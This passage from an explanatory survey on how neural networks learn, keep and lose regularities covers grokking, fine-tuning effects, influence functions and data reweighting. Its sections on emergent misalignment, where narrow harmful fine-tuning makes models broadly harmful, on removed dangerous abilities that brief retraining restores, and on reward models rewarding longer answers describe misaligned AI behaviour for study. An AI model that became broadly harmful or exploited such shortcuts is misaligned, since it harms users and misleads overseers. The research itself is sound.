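The first boundary depends on which circuit develops faster. The induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, but memorising takes longer when there are more chains. The circuit that predicts better early on contributes more to the output and receives more of the later weight updates, so its advantage grows. Near the boundary, the outcome also depends on the random seed. Among 64 networks trained on 94 chains with different seeds, some formed an induction head early and the others never formed one during the experiment.

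To test this explanation, Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction head without changing the data or the architecture, and the number of chains at the boundary roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving the network each chain's identity, the number rose tenfold. More varied data therefore favour the general rule here mainly by slowing memorisation.

The second boundary probably depends on how many chains the network can store. Below it, memorising eventually gives a lower loss, so the network generalises for a while and then stops. The generalising period lasts longer as K approaches the boundary, growing roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)². Gibson and colleagues could not observe the boundary directly, because a network that still generalises might memorise later. They estimated it at 7,000 by extrapolating from the lengths of these periods, while the share of chains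 that networks had memorised gave an estimate of about 5,000.

The threshold that Raventós and colleagues found resembles this second boundary. Below it, their small networks also moved towards the general formula before moving away from it, and extra capacity raised the threshold.

A task recognition head can also generalise. A simplified version of the circuit predicted new chains well when there were enough training chains and the task vector was long enough to hold all 100 transition probabilities. So finding this circuit in a network does not show that the network has only memorised. Researchers have found both induction heads and task vectors in large language models, but Gibson and colleagues say nobody has found the circuit that produces the task vectors. It is unknown whether similar boundaries exist in those models.

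### A small penalty on the weights

Experiments with unchanged data show that other factors also affect which regularity is learned. In *Interpretable machine learning for inferring the phase boundaries in a nonequilibrium system*, Casert, Vieijra and colleagues (2018) trained networks to recognise physical phases in a simulation of flocking. Particles hop around a grid and tend to align with others on the same square. At high temperatures they form a gas with no common direction, and at low temperatures a liquid that moves together. In between, a dense band of liquid moves through a gas. All the training examples averaged three particles per square.

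The researchers added a penalty on large weights to the loss,

total loss = average loss on the examples + λ Σ w²,

where the sum runs over all the weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, the networks were perfect on new examples at the training density but often failed at other densities. With a small positive λ, they were about as accurate at the training density and also located the phase boundaries well at densities from 0.5 to 8.

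The two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) shows how this can happen. If all training inputs lie between 0 and 1, the data leave the −2 unchanged, but the penalty shrinks it towards zero at every step. Once it is close to zero, the output keeps growing above 1 instead of turning down. The penalty has changed the rule in a region without data, but the new rule may be wrong.

To see which features the flocking networks used, Casert and colleagues mapped how strongly each square of the grid affected the classification. The network trained without the penalty relied on scattered local details, while the one trained with it relied on the edges between liquid and gas. But they describe training the networks for these maps on all the densities, so the maps are only indirect evidence about the networks that had to extrapolate from a single density.

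### The same algorithm in a different circuit

The learning rule can also affect the solution. It consists of a method for calculating a learning signal for each neuron and an optimiser that turns these signals into weight changes. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) compared learning rules on addition modulo 31, using the same training pairs and starting weights.

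In the usual setup, some neurons receive much stronger signals than others. The researchers gave every neuron in the first hidden layer a signal of equal size without changing its direction. They then estimated how many of the layer's 256 neurons the network used with the formula

effective number = (Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²,

where aⱼ is the size of neuron j's outgoing weights. For example, four neurons with sizes 1, 1, 0 and 0 count as two. The effective number was about 154 in the usual setup and 254 with equal signals, while test accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%.

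Sager and colleagues conclude that both networks add by the same method, based on angles around a circle, rather than by the Pizza algorithm. The trigonometric formula gave the right answer for every held-out pair but accounted for only 57% of the variance in the usual network's scores and 42% in the other's, so the networks may differ in ways that the formula does not capture.

Weight decay explains most of the difference in size, because neurons with weak signals cannot make up for how much it shrinks their weights. Adjusting the decay for each neuron, without changing the signals, led the network to use nearly all its neurons again.

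Grokking requires a large enough training set, but some learning rules did not lead to a general solution even with this one. Feedback alignment, which uses fixed random weights to calculate error signals, only memorised the training pairs. Its accuracy on other pairs stayed near zero for 15,000 passes through the data.

Circuit size also affected later learning. When Sager and colleagues fine-tuned the addition networks on subtraction, the network with the smaller circuit needed 640 passes to reach 90% accuracy, while the one with the larger circuit needed 1,540. A new network needed 1,410. Removing the nearly unused neurons from the network with the smaller circuit before fine-tuning eliminated about two thirds of its advantage. Like the cancelling neurons in the four-neuron network g, these neurons barely affect the current outputs but change how the network responds to further training.

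The adjustment to weight decay also reduced the share of nearly unused neurons in the MLPs of a language model with 30 million parameters, from 24% to 1.3%, so the explanation for unused neurons applies to language too. The experiment did not test whether the model learned different regularities.

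## What happens to a learned regularity when training continues on different data?

When training continues on different data, a learned regularity can stay the same, become stronger, be replaced by another, or remain in the weights without controlling the output. Researchers cannot always distinguish these outcomes by measuring accuracy on the old task. If accuracy is low, the network may have replaced the old rule or may only be overriding it. A network that still performs well may be using the old circuit or a new one. Researchers therefore also examine the network's internals, or retrain it and measure how quickly the old behaviour returns.

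### When is memorising cheaper than a general rule?

Grokking is a jump in accuracy on unseen examples long after a network has fitted its training examples. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attribute it to a difference in efficiency between two competing circuits. One circuit memorises the training examples, and the other carries out a general rule, such as the Clock algorithm for modular addition.

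Higher scores for the right answers lower the loss on the training examples, but a circuit needs larger weights to produce higher scores, and weight decay penalises large weights. A circuit that reaches a given score with smaller weights is more efficient, so it should end up contributing more to the output.

The general circuit needs the same size of weights to give the right answers a certain score however many training examples there are, because the Clock algorithm handles a new pair of numbers without any change. The memorising circuit needs larger weights as examples are added, because it must store each new pair. The critical dataset size is the number of examples at which both circuits need weights of the same size. For example, if memorising needed 1 unit of weight size per 100 pairs and the general circuit needed 10 units, the critical dataset size would be 1,000 pairs. The memorising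 circuit would need smaller weights below that number, and the general circuit would need smaller weights above it.

Varma and colleagues measured how the size of the weights depended on the number of training pairs, for both memorising and general networks, on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random answers, so that these could only memorise. For the general circuit, they used networks trained on many pairs and checked that the trigonometric formulas accounted for over 95% of the size of their scores. As expected, the memorising networks needed larger weights when they had more pairs to learn, and the general ones did not. But efficiency varied a lot between random seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than some general ones.

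### Ungrokking

The theory predicts that if a network already follows the general rule and training continues on fewer examples than the critical size, the network will gradually stop following the rule, because memorising becomes the more efficient way to fit the examples. This should happen even though every example in the continued training agrees with the rule. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking.

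When networks trained on all 12,769 pairs continued training on a small enough subset, their accuracy on the other pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed perfect. With subsets of about 800 to 1,000 pairs, or 6% to 8% of the total, some networks ended at around 70%, apparently with a mixture of the two circuits.

The drop came at the same subset size whether weight decay was strong or weak. The theory predicts this too, since stronger weight decay penalizes both circuits more without changing which is penalized less. Ungrokking also occurred in many of the nine other tasks tested, and in most of these the strength of weight decay again did not affect where it happened. In the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, by contrast, weight decay shifted the threshold.

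The critical size also depends on where training starts. Varma and colleagues trained 200 new networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and at least six clearly settled at middling accuracy. One reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, more than twice the number used for the networks that started from the general rule. Evidently, a network that already has the general circuit can keep part of it when trained on a dataset too small for a new network to find it. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size an "oversimplified concept".

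The theory also doesn't explain why networks sometimes grok without weight decay, so something else must also favour general circuits. The sharp change requires a clear gap in efficiency between memorising and general circuits. A language model has many circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, and their efficiency varies widely, so it may change more gradually.

Fine-tuning, like ungrokking, usually involves a smaller dataset than the original training. But Varma and colleagues kept training until the networks stopped changing, while most fine-tuning is brief and changes the weights only slightly. The old circuit may therefore remain after fine-tuning, even if the network no longer shows the behaviour it produced.

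### Lost or only hidden?

*Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines forgetting as the loss of information that a learner had before an update. It distinguishes this from a fall in performance, because a learner can lose knowledge that its current task does not test. The definition relies on the learner's predictions, so it is not designed to find an ability that survives only in the weights.

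In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked for such abilities in small transformers that count letters. During pretraining, a marker before each string specified which letter to count. In one version, the letter was "a" 99.9% of the time and "b" the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned the network to count only b's.

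In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than it had a's. A network that can count a's can then get every answer right with

output = g(f(x)), where f(x) is the number of a's and g(n) = n + 1.

This gives 5 for a string with four a's and five b's, which is correct, but it also gives 5 for a string with four a's and nine b's. Jain and colleagues call g a wrapper because it changes how the network uses an ability without changing the ability itself.

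The networks that had rarely counted b's in pretraining did well on new strings with the correlation and badly on strings without it, and they lost their accuracy at counting a's. Networks that had counted b's more often in pretraining learned to count them properly, as long as some of the fine-tuning strings lacked the correlation. What a network had already learned therefore affected whether it adopted the shortcut.

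Three tests suggested that the ability to count a's was still there:

- A linear probe could usually recover the number of a's from the fine-tuned network's activations about as well as from the original network's.
- Removing just 5 to 15 neurons made the network better at counting a's again and worse at the new task, if fine-tuning had changed the weights in small steps.
- Further training on the original task, which the researchers call reverse fine-tuning, brought the ability back quickly.

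The pruning result is stronger evidence than the probe because removing a few neurons is unlikely to create a counting procedure that was not already there, even though the researchers chose the neurons whose removal helped most with counting a's. In the earlier four-neuron network, for example, removing one of the two cancelling neurons restores the other's effect.

The network relearned the old task in 100 to 1,000 steps when pretraining had included many b's, and in about 3,000 when it had included very few. A comparison network that had first learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps and a larger step size to learn to count a's. The network that took 3,000 steps needed a third fewer, which shows that it had kept something useful, though possibly much less than the whole ability. When fine-tuning used a larger step size, the probes also found less information about a's in networks that had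 rarely counted b's.

Jain and colleagues then tried something closer to ordinary language. They trained models to write children's stories with features such as a plot twist, and fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. They used several methods, including one that added randomised instructions to training on stories without twists. Finally, they trained the models to write twists again and compared them with a model whose original training data had contained none:

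| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists removed, larger fine-tuning steps | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists removed, smaller fine-tuning steps | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The percentages are the share of stories that another language model judged to have a twist. The first two rows come from the method with randomised instructions, which gives the fairest comparison because all three models start from the same level. With some other methods, up to 69% of stories still had a twist before retraining, so there was little to recover.

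Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 16 stories. If so, a figure of 56% would have a margin of error of about 24 points. The loss during retraining is better evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the comparison models never reached.

If fine-tuning often adds only a wrapper, a model may appear to have lost a dangerous ability that a little more training would restore. Jain and colleagues warn that someone could restore it by accident while fine-tuning the model for an unrelated purpose.

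### A circuit that became stronger

Further training can also improve an ability it does not target. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied a task in which a language model reads a list such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and has to complete "Box F contains the". With seven boxes, Llama-7B gets this right 66% of the time, while two versions further trained on arithmetic get it right 82% of the time.

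The researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. Some heads work out the queried box's position in the list. Others pass this position to the end of the prompt, and a last group copies the object at that position in the list. To check that the heads carry a position, the researchers patched the heads' activations from a prompt that asked about the third box into one that asked about the first. The model then tended to name the third object in the second prompt's list.

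They tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models by replacing the other heads' activations with averages and leaving the MLPs alone:

| Model | Further training | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, same 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations with users | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, through a small addition to the weights | 82% | 73% |
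| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads got at most 1%. The old circuit therefore still worked after fine-tuning, and it worked better in the two arithmetic models than in Llama-7B. But it accounts for only 7 of the 16 points that Goat-7B gained and 6 of the 16 that FLoat-7B gained. When the researchers searched those models separately, they found circuits of 175 heads that included roughly all the original ones. Fine-tuning had improved the old heads and added new ones that did the same jobs.

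To find the improved step, they gave Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model the same prompt and patched activations from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B. Patching the heads that copy the object raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned models' accuracy. It is surprising that patching between the models works at all, since they could have come to represent the information in incompatible ways. But the copying heads come last in the circuit, so their outputs also reflect any earlier improvements, and the result does not show that their own weights improved most. Patching the heads that pass on the position also helped considerably, so at least some of the improvement happened earlier in the circuit.

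### Can a map of the circuit go out of date?

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) followed a model with 124 million parameters as it trained first on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and then on another, OpenWebText. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it put at least 50 times as much attention on the token after an earlier copy of the current one as it would if it attended evenly to all tokens, which is about 20% of its attention in a sequence of 256 tokens.

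Five heads met this standard before the switch, and the same five did at the end, with about the same strength. Six smaller models that Xu trained from different seeds used different sets of heads for a similar task, so the architecture does not force a network to use particular heads. The five heads presumably kept their role because copying what followed an earlier occurrence helps predict text in both corpora.

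Xu points out that both corpora are English web text, that the second phase was short, and that the model was already well trained. Training on computer code or another language might have changed more. Reweighting the training data, for instance, can suppress an induction circuit.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, found much larger changes when they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B on specific tasks. They used patching to measure the effect I of each connection on the output. Their measure of circuit change is

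circuit distance = Σ |I_before − I_after|,

where the sum runs over all connections, and they divide the result by the range of effects so that they can compare tasks. A second measure, circuit stability, uses two random samples of the task's examples. It is the rank correlation between the circuits that the two samples give, so it is high when the same connections matter most in both.

Circuits changed considerably even for a task on which the model was already over 85% accurate. Connections in attention layers changed more than those in MLPs and were less stable across samples. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that skills such as copying a pattern move easily around the network, while factual knowledge stays in place. Part of the difference could be due to the formula used to measure it, which sums over connections and so gives larger values for layer types with more connections.

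This seems to contradict Prakash and colleagues, but circuit distance does not distinguish a circuit that moves from one that grows stronger. Take three connections with effects of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3:

| Change | Effects afterwards | Circuit distance before scaling | Rank correlation with the old effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work moves to the second connection | 0.2, 0.7, 0.3 | 1.2 | −1 |
| Every effect doubles | 1.6, 0.2, 0.6 | 1.2 | 1 |

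The distance is the same in both cases, but a circuit map made before the training would mislead a researcher in the first case and remain useful in the second. A rank correlation between the circuits before and after training would distinguish the two cases. Circuit stability does not distinguish them because it compares two samples at the same point in training. The studies also trained their models differently. Prakash and colleagues tested an ability that the fine-tuning did not target, while Chen and colleagues trained on both the task whose circuit they followed and a second task.

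People often fine-tune only the parts of a network that seem responsible for a task, hoping to leave other abilities unchanged. Chen and colleagues also tested whether a circuit found before fine-tuning shows which weights to train. They trained 800 parts from the old circuit and froze the rest of the network. On arithmetic, this gave better results than training everything, but hardly better than training 800 parts chosen at random. The benefit apparently came from training fewer weights.

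They repeated the comparison while training a model to lose an ability:

| Ability to remove | Parts trained | Errors on that ability | Accuracy on another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about biology | all | 68.5% | 46.7% |
| | random | 71.6% | 44.1% |
| | from the old circuit | 73.6% | 45.7% |
| Induction | all | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| | random | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| | from the old circuit | 95.5% | 36.7% |

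The old circuit was a somewhat better guide than chance for biology and hardly better for induction. This is modest evidence for the claim that knowledge in MLPs moves less, because the advantage for biology is only about two points.

Chen and colleagues suspect that relying on a circuit found before fine-tuning leads researchers to freeze parts of the model that would have become important later. To test this, they fine-tuned a model without freezing any parts, found its circuit afterwards, and used that circuit to choose which parts of the original model to train. On arithmetic, this clearly improved accuracy on both the target task and the other task. The method is not yet practical, because choosing which parts to train first requires a complete fine-tuning run.

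### Why can a narrow dataset teach a broad rule?

Fine-tuning can also teach a model a new regularity that applies far beyond the new data. In emergent misalignment, a language model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of harmful example becomes harmful in many other settings. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues) reports that a survey of experts before the first results came out showed this was highly unexpected.

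Suppose that every fine-tuning example is a medical question with a harmful answer. "Give harmful answers to medical questions" and "give harmful answers" both fit this data perfectly, just as two rules fitted the bracket strings. A very simple model shows why training may not choose the narrow one. Let the tendency to give a harmful answer be

h = b + w·m,

where m is 1 for medical questions and 0 for others. The weights b and w start at zero, and the data require h = 1 when m = 1.

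| Solution | b | w | h, medical | h, other | b² + w² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fully general | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Found by gradient descent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Since every example has m = 1, b and w have the same effect on the loss and grow together. The model ends up halfway to giving harmful answers to every question. This solution has half the squared weight of the narrow one, so it is more efficient in the same sense that a general circuit for addition is.

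The narrow solution is not stable here either. If training starts from it with a little weight decay, the decay shrinks w, and training on the examples then raises b and w equally to compensate. Repeating this moves the model towards equal weights. To keep the rule narrow, the training data must also include other questions with harmless answers, which hold b near zero.

The result also depends on what the model has already learned. Suppose b multiplies an existing feature with activity r on every question, so that h = r·b + w·m. Gradient descent then produces a tendency of r²/(r² + 1) on other questions. This is 0.2 for r = 0.5 and 0.8 for r = 2, so the new behaviour spreads further when the existing feature is stronger.

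*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports an effect of this kind in small models trained on artificial tasks. Each task had a normal and a "misaligned" variant, and the models saw different amounts of the misaligned variant in pretraining. Eight steps of fine-tuning then taught them the misaligned variant of one task in one domain. For a hard task, the change in other domains was about 20% as large as in the fine-tuned domain when pretraining had included the least misaligned data, and about 37% as large when it had included the most.

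Real language models have far more than two weights to adjust, but the change that makes them broadly harmful can still be simple. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, produced a simplified case in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with rank-1 adapters on only nine layers. A rank-1 adapter changes a weight matrix W to W + uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors, so the layer's output becomes

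Wh + (v·h)u.

Here h stands for the layer's input activations. The adapter shifts the output along the same direction u for every input and can vary only the size and sign of the shift. For the adapter to affect only medical questions, v·h has to be close to zero for all other inputs.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, similarly found that narrow fine-tuning shifted activations in partly the same directions on training prompts and unrelated test prompts, with moderate to high overlap. The researchers could also predict how harmful the fine-tuned model would be on particular test prompts from the original model's activations on those prompts. This suggests that the behaviour's uneven spread depends partly on which prompts the original model already treated as similar.

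They also looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning schedule for one of the datasets. No successful run fitted the training data equally well while behaving clearly better elsewhere. One would expect this if narrow solutions were inefficient or unstable, but a search on one dataset could easily have missed them. The schedules also left the data unchanged, and in the two-weight model the narrow rule becomes the best solution only when the data change.

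## Can one predict which data will change which regularity?

In the two-weight model of harmful answers, the equations show which extra examples would keep the rule narrow. Real networks have too many weights for this, so most of the experiments described so far changed the data and trained again to find the effect. Two related methods are meant to calculate the effect beforehand. Influence functions estimate how giving one training example more or less weight in training would change a network's outputs. Susceptibilities can estimate how a shift in the data would affect one part of the network.

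### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how much the loss on a test example t would change if a training example z counted slightly more. Let L be the average training loss, and let ℓ_z and ℓ_t be the losses on the two examples. If we add ε·ℓ_z to the training loss, the best weights move a little. The slope of the total loss must be zero at the new minimum, so to first order

H·(change in weights) + ε∇ℓ_z = 0.

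The gradient ∇ℓ_z lists the slope of the loss on z with respect to each weight. The Hessian H contains the second derivatives of L, which measure how sharply the training loss curves. Solving for the change in weights and multiplying by the slope of the test loss gives the effect per unit of ε:

influence of z on t = −∇ℓ_t · H⁻¹∇ℓ_z.

A training example helps a test example if the weight changes that lower the loss on one also lower it on the other. The effect is larger where the training loss is flatter, because the weights then move further.

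For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and outputs w for every input. The training targets are 1, 2 and 6, and the loss is half the squared error, so the best w is 3 and H is 1. For a test target of 4, the slope of the test loss is 3 − 4 = −1. The slope for the training target 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so its influence is −(−1)(−3) = −3. With ε = 0.1, the formula predicts that the test loss will fall by 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.2. Retraining gives w = 3.27 and a test loss of 0.26. Adding a full second copy of the 6 corresponds to ε = 1/3. The formula then predicts a test loss of −0.5, which is impossible for a squared error, and the true value is 0.03. The formula predicts the right direction in both cases but is accurate only for small changes.

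Wang and Murfet note that researchers have used influence functions to select training data and find mislabelled examples. These functions usually estimate the effect of training data on a prediction or a loss, so they do not show which part of the network would change.

The formula also fails if the training loss is completely flat in some direction, because H then has no inverse. This happens in the two-neuron network when all the training inputs lie between 0 and 1, since changing the −2 has no effect on the loss. Large networks have many such directions.

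### Sampling instead of inverting

A Bayesian version of the method avoids the inverse by considering many weight settings near the trained weights w*. Each setting w gets a probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where n is the number of training examples. The first term makes settings with a high training loss unlikely, and the second keeps the settings close to w*. The constants β and γ control how strongly.

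Adding ε·ℓ_z to the training loss multiplies each setting's probability by exp(−nβε·ℓ_z(w)), so settings with a low loss on z become more likely. If those settings also tend to have a low loss on t, the average loss on t falls. To first order,

change in the average of ℓ_t per unit of ε = −nβ·Cov(ℓ_t, ℓ_z).

The covariance is the average product of the two losses' deviations from their means. In the one-weight model, suppose we sample one setting on each side of the best one:

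| w | Loss on the test target 4 | Loss on the training target 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 0.605 | 4.805 |
| 3.1 | 0.405 | 4.205 |

The deviations are 0.1 and 0.3, so the covariance is 0.03. The sampled weights have a variance of 0.01, which corresponds to nβ = 100 in this model. Multiplying the covariance by −nβ gives −100 × 0.03 = −3. This matches the influence function and requires no inversion.

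### Susceptibilities

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, apply the same idea to parts of a network. They took the name from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to an external field. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a component C, such as an attention head, and a property of it. They use φ_C(w) = L(w) − L(w*), where only the weights in C may vary. Its average is high if small changes to the component do a lot of harm.
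2. Shift the training data q slightly towards another source q′, such as computer code: q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′.
3. Define the susceptibility as the rate at which the average of φ_C responds, χ = (1/nβ)·d⟨φ_C⟩/dh at h = 0, where the angle brackets mean the average over the sampled weights.
4. Calculate it from samples for the original data, using χ = −Cov(φ_C, L′ − L), where L′ is the loss on the other source.

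The fourth step makes the method practical because it requires no retraining. Baker and colleagues start from the trained weights and run gradient descent with random noise added at every step. They record both losses as the weights change, then compute their covariance.

The other source can be as small as one token in one context, so each token in its context has a score for each head. A head's susceptibility to a shift toward a larger source is its average score over the tokens in that source.

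Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average from its scores. A negative score then means that changes to the head that harm the network overall also tend to make the token less likely, which they interpret as a sign that the head helps to predict the token. A positive score suggests that the head makes the token less likely, perhaps by promoting a different one.

They tried this on a 3-million-parameter language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. They put the scores in a table with a row for each token and a column for each head, and used principal component analysis to find heads whose scores vary together. This separated the heads that carry out induction, described below, from the others.

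The scores were almost uncorrelated with the change in a token's loss after ablating a head. Baker and colleagues conclude that the scores contain information that ablation does not provide. But the low correlation also means that ablation can't confirm what one infers about a head from the scores. A stronger test is to use the scores to choose a change to the data, then see what the network learns.

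### The local learning coefficient

The average of φ_C measures how tightly the solution constrains a component's weights. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed as a theory of Bayesian learning, defines a similar quantity for whole solutions. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. The local learning coefficient λ describes how fast this volume shrinks with ε, which is roughly as ε^λ:

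| Loss near the minimum | Share of the volume left when ε halves | λ |
|---|---|---|
| u² | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| u² + v² | 0.50 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| u⁴ | 0.84 | 0.25 |

The third case occurs in the four-neuron network g, whose extra neurons have outgoing weights of 5 and −5. If we change these weights by u and v, the output changes by (u + v)·ReLU(x − 3), so the two weights count as one because the loss depends only on u + v.

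The coefficient matters when two solutions, A and B, both fit the data. According to the theory, with the smaller terms left out,

log(probability of A / probability of B) ≈ n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A)·log n.

If both solutions have the same loss, the first term is zero and the simpler solution, the one with the lower λ, is more probable because more of the weight settings near it have a low loss. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 0.5 in λ, the odds in its favor are about 100 to 1.

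A simpler solution can be more probable than one with a slightly lower loss. If its loss is higher by 0.001 and its λ is lower by 0.5, the odds are about 12 to 1 in its favour with 1,000 examples, but about 220 to 1 against it with 10,000. The amount of data also affects which solution is favoured in the explanation of grokking by circuit efficiency, but there simplicity is measured by the size of a solution's weights rather than the volume around it.

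Researchers estimate λ by averaging the rise in loss across the sampled weights and multiplying by nβ. The average of φ_C is the same average rise when only one component varies. So a susceptibility is, up to a constant, the rate at which a component's coefficient changes with the data.

### Working backwards from the change one wants

Wang and Murfet's *Patterning* reverses the calculation. Instead of asking what a shift in the data would do, it asks which shift would produce a desired change in the network. Let μ be a list of properties and h a list of the weights on the training examples. The susceptibilities form a table χ with one row per property and one column per example, and for small changes

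dμ = χ dh,

leaving out constant factors. We choose dμ and need to find dh. There are usually far more examples than properties, so many different changes would work, and Wang and Murfet choose the smallest. The smallest change contains nothing that leaves μ unaffected, so it must be a combination of the rows of χ, which we can write as dh = χᵀa. Putting this into the first equation gives χχᵀa = dμ, and if the rows are independent,

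dh = χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹dμ = χ†dμ.

The matrix χ† is called the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse.

Suppose we want networks to learn the nested rule for brackets instead of the equal-count rule. We should then lower λ for the nested solution and raise it for the equal-count solution. With three training strings and made-up susceptibilities, the calculation is:

| | String 1 | String 2 | String 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
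| Effect on λ of the nested solution | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Effect on λ of the equal-count solution | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Change in weight, for dμ = (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The first string makes only the nested solution more complex, so it should count less. The second makes only the equal-count solution more complex, so it should count more. The third affects both equally, so its weight stays the same. Each change in weight is the second row minus the first, a difference that Wang and Murfet call the susceptibility gap. The exact answer is proportional to this gap whenever the two rows have equal length.

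The formula also shows that reweighting cannot change a property that no training example affects. If the examples affect it only weakly, the formula requires large changes in weight and magnifies any errors in χ.

### Speeding up and suppressing induction

Induction means continuing a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. After "Marta Quill opened the door. Marta", a model that uses induction predicts "Quill". It uses the same kind of circuit as the networks trained on Markov chains. An early head records the previous token at each position, and a later head finds a position where that recorded token matches the current one.

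Wang and Murfet tried to control when this circuit forms in the model with 3 million parameters. The second principal component of the table of token scores accounts for only about 2% of the variance, but it has strongly negative values for tokens that continue a repeated sequence. Wang and Murfet trained new models in which tokens with a value below −2 counted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as usual in the loss. Tokens with a value above 0 kept their normal weight, and the weight changed gradually between −2 and 0. At the highest setting, for example, a token with a value of −1 counted 2.5 times as much as usual.

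They trained four models with each setting and measured how strongly heads attended to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. Induction heads hardly formed with a weight of 0, and formed earlier than usual with weights of 2 and 4. Models with normal weights typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

This result isn't very surprising, because a model is unlikely to learn to continue repeated sequences if its training doesn't reward doing so. The experiment is good evidence that the scores identify the right tokens without anyone having to define a repeated sequence beforehand. But it doesn't show that they do this better than a simple search for repeated pairs of tokens, which would take far less computation. Calculating the scores took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

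The changes also had side effects. With a weight of 0, the heads responded somewhat differently to word endings, numbers and opening brackets. On the original data, loss was lowest for the models with normal weights and highest for those with a weight of 0.

### Choosing between two rules for brackets

The bracket experiment is a harder test because both rules fit all the training data. Wang and Murfet started with 30 of the networks that Li and colleagues had trained and calculated susceptibilities for 1,024 training strings. They compared the three networks that followed the nested rule most closely with the three that followed it least. Two kinds of string stood out:

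- "Almost nested" strings are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, such as "(())))". Giving them more weight should raise λ for the nested solution.
- "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than the other, and closing brackets are ahead for at least as much of the string as opening brackets, as in "))()". Giving them more weight should raise λ for the equal-count solution.

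Both rules reject all these strings, so adding them does not directly tell a network which rule is correct. Wang and Murfet made two new training sets by replacing some of the rejected strings with many copies of one kind or the other. They then trained 100 networks on each version and tested them on strings that only the equal-count rule accepts:

| Training set | Mean accuracy under the nested rule | Change in λ |
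|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | – |
| More almost nested strings | 0.004 | rose for nested networks, hardly changed for equal-count ones |
| More almost equal strings | 0.497 | fell for all, most for nested networks |

With more almost nested strings, all 100 networks learned the equal-count rule, as predicted. With more almost equal strings, more networks learned the nested rule. These strings were meant to have this effect by making the equal-count solution more complex, but they made both solutions simpler, and simplified the nested one more.

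A possible explanation for both results is that these strings break the nested rule at many positions, so a network that detects violations can reject them easily. An almost nested string breaks the rule only near the end. Wang and Murfet did not test this explanation. They suggest that the changes were too large for the linear approximation. The first new set replaced 37% of the rejected strings and the second replaced 67%.

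The experiment shows that small differences between examples can decide which rule a network learns, even when both rules give the same answer on every example. But to calculate the susceptibilities, Wang and Murfet needed networks that already followed each rule, and they found these using strings on which the rules give different answers. Somebody who has such strings could add them to the training data instead. The method would be more useful if one could recognise networks that follow the desired rule without such strings, for example from the attention patterns that help predict a network's rule.

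### Reward models that prefer long answers

A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers use these scores to train the language model. The reward model learns from pairs of responses, with one in each pair marked as preferred. In many datasets the preferred response is usually the longer one, so the reward model may learn the shortcut "longer is better".

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to weaken this shortcut in a 9-billion-parameter reward model built from Google's Gemma 2. They used RM-Bench, a test that varies the style of correct and incorrect responses. In its Easy part, the correct response is longer or has more formatting than the incorrect one. In the Hard part this is reversed, and in the Normal part the styles match. A model that relies on length does well on Easy and badly on Hard.

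Their properties were the losses on the three parts. They chose the target dμ = (2, −1, −2), which means a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on the other two. Each of the 74,508 training pairs then got the weight

ρ = 1 + α(χ†dμ), with α = 250.

About 5% of the pairs had negative weights. For these pairs, they swapped the better and worse responses and made the weight positive. In a second version, they set separate targets for five kinds of prompt, which gave fifteen properties. The table shows accuracy in per cent after retraining, averaged over five runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate test.

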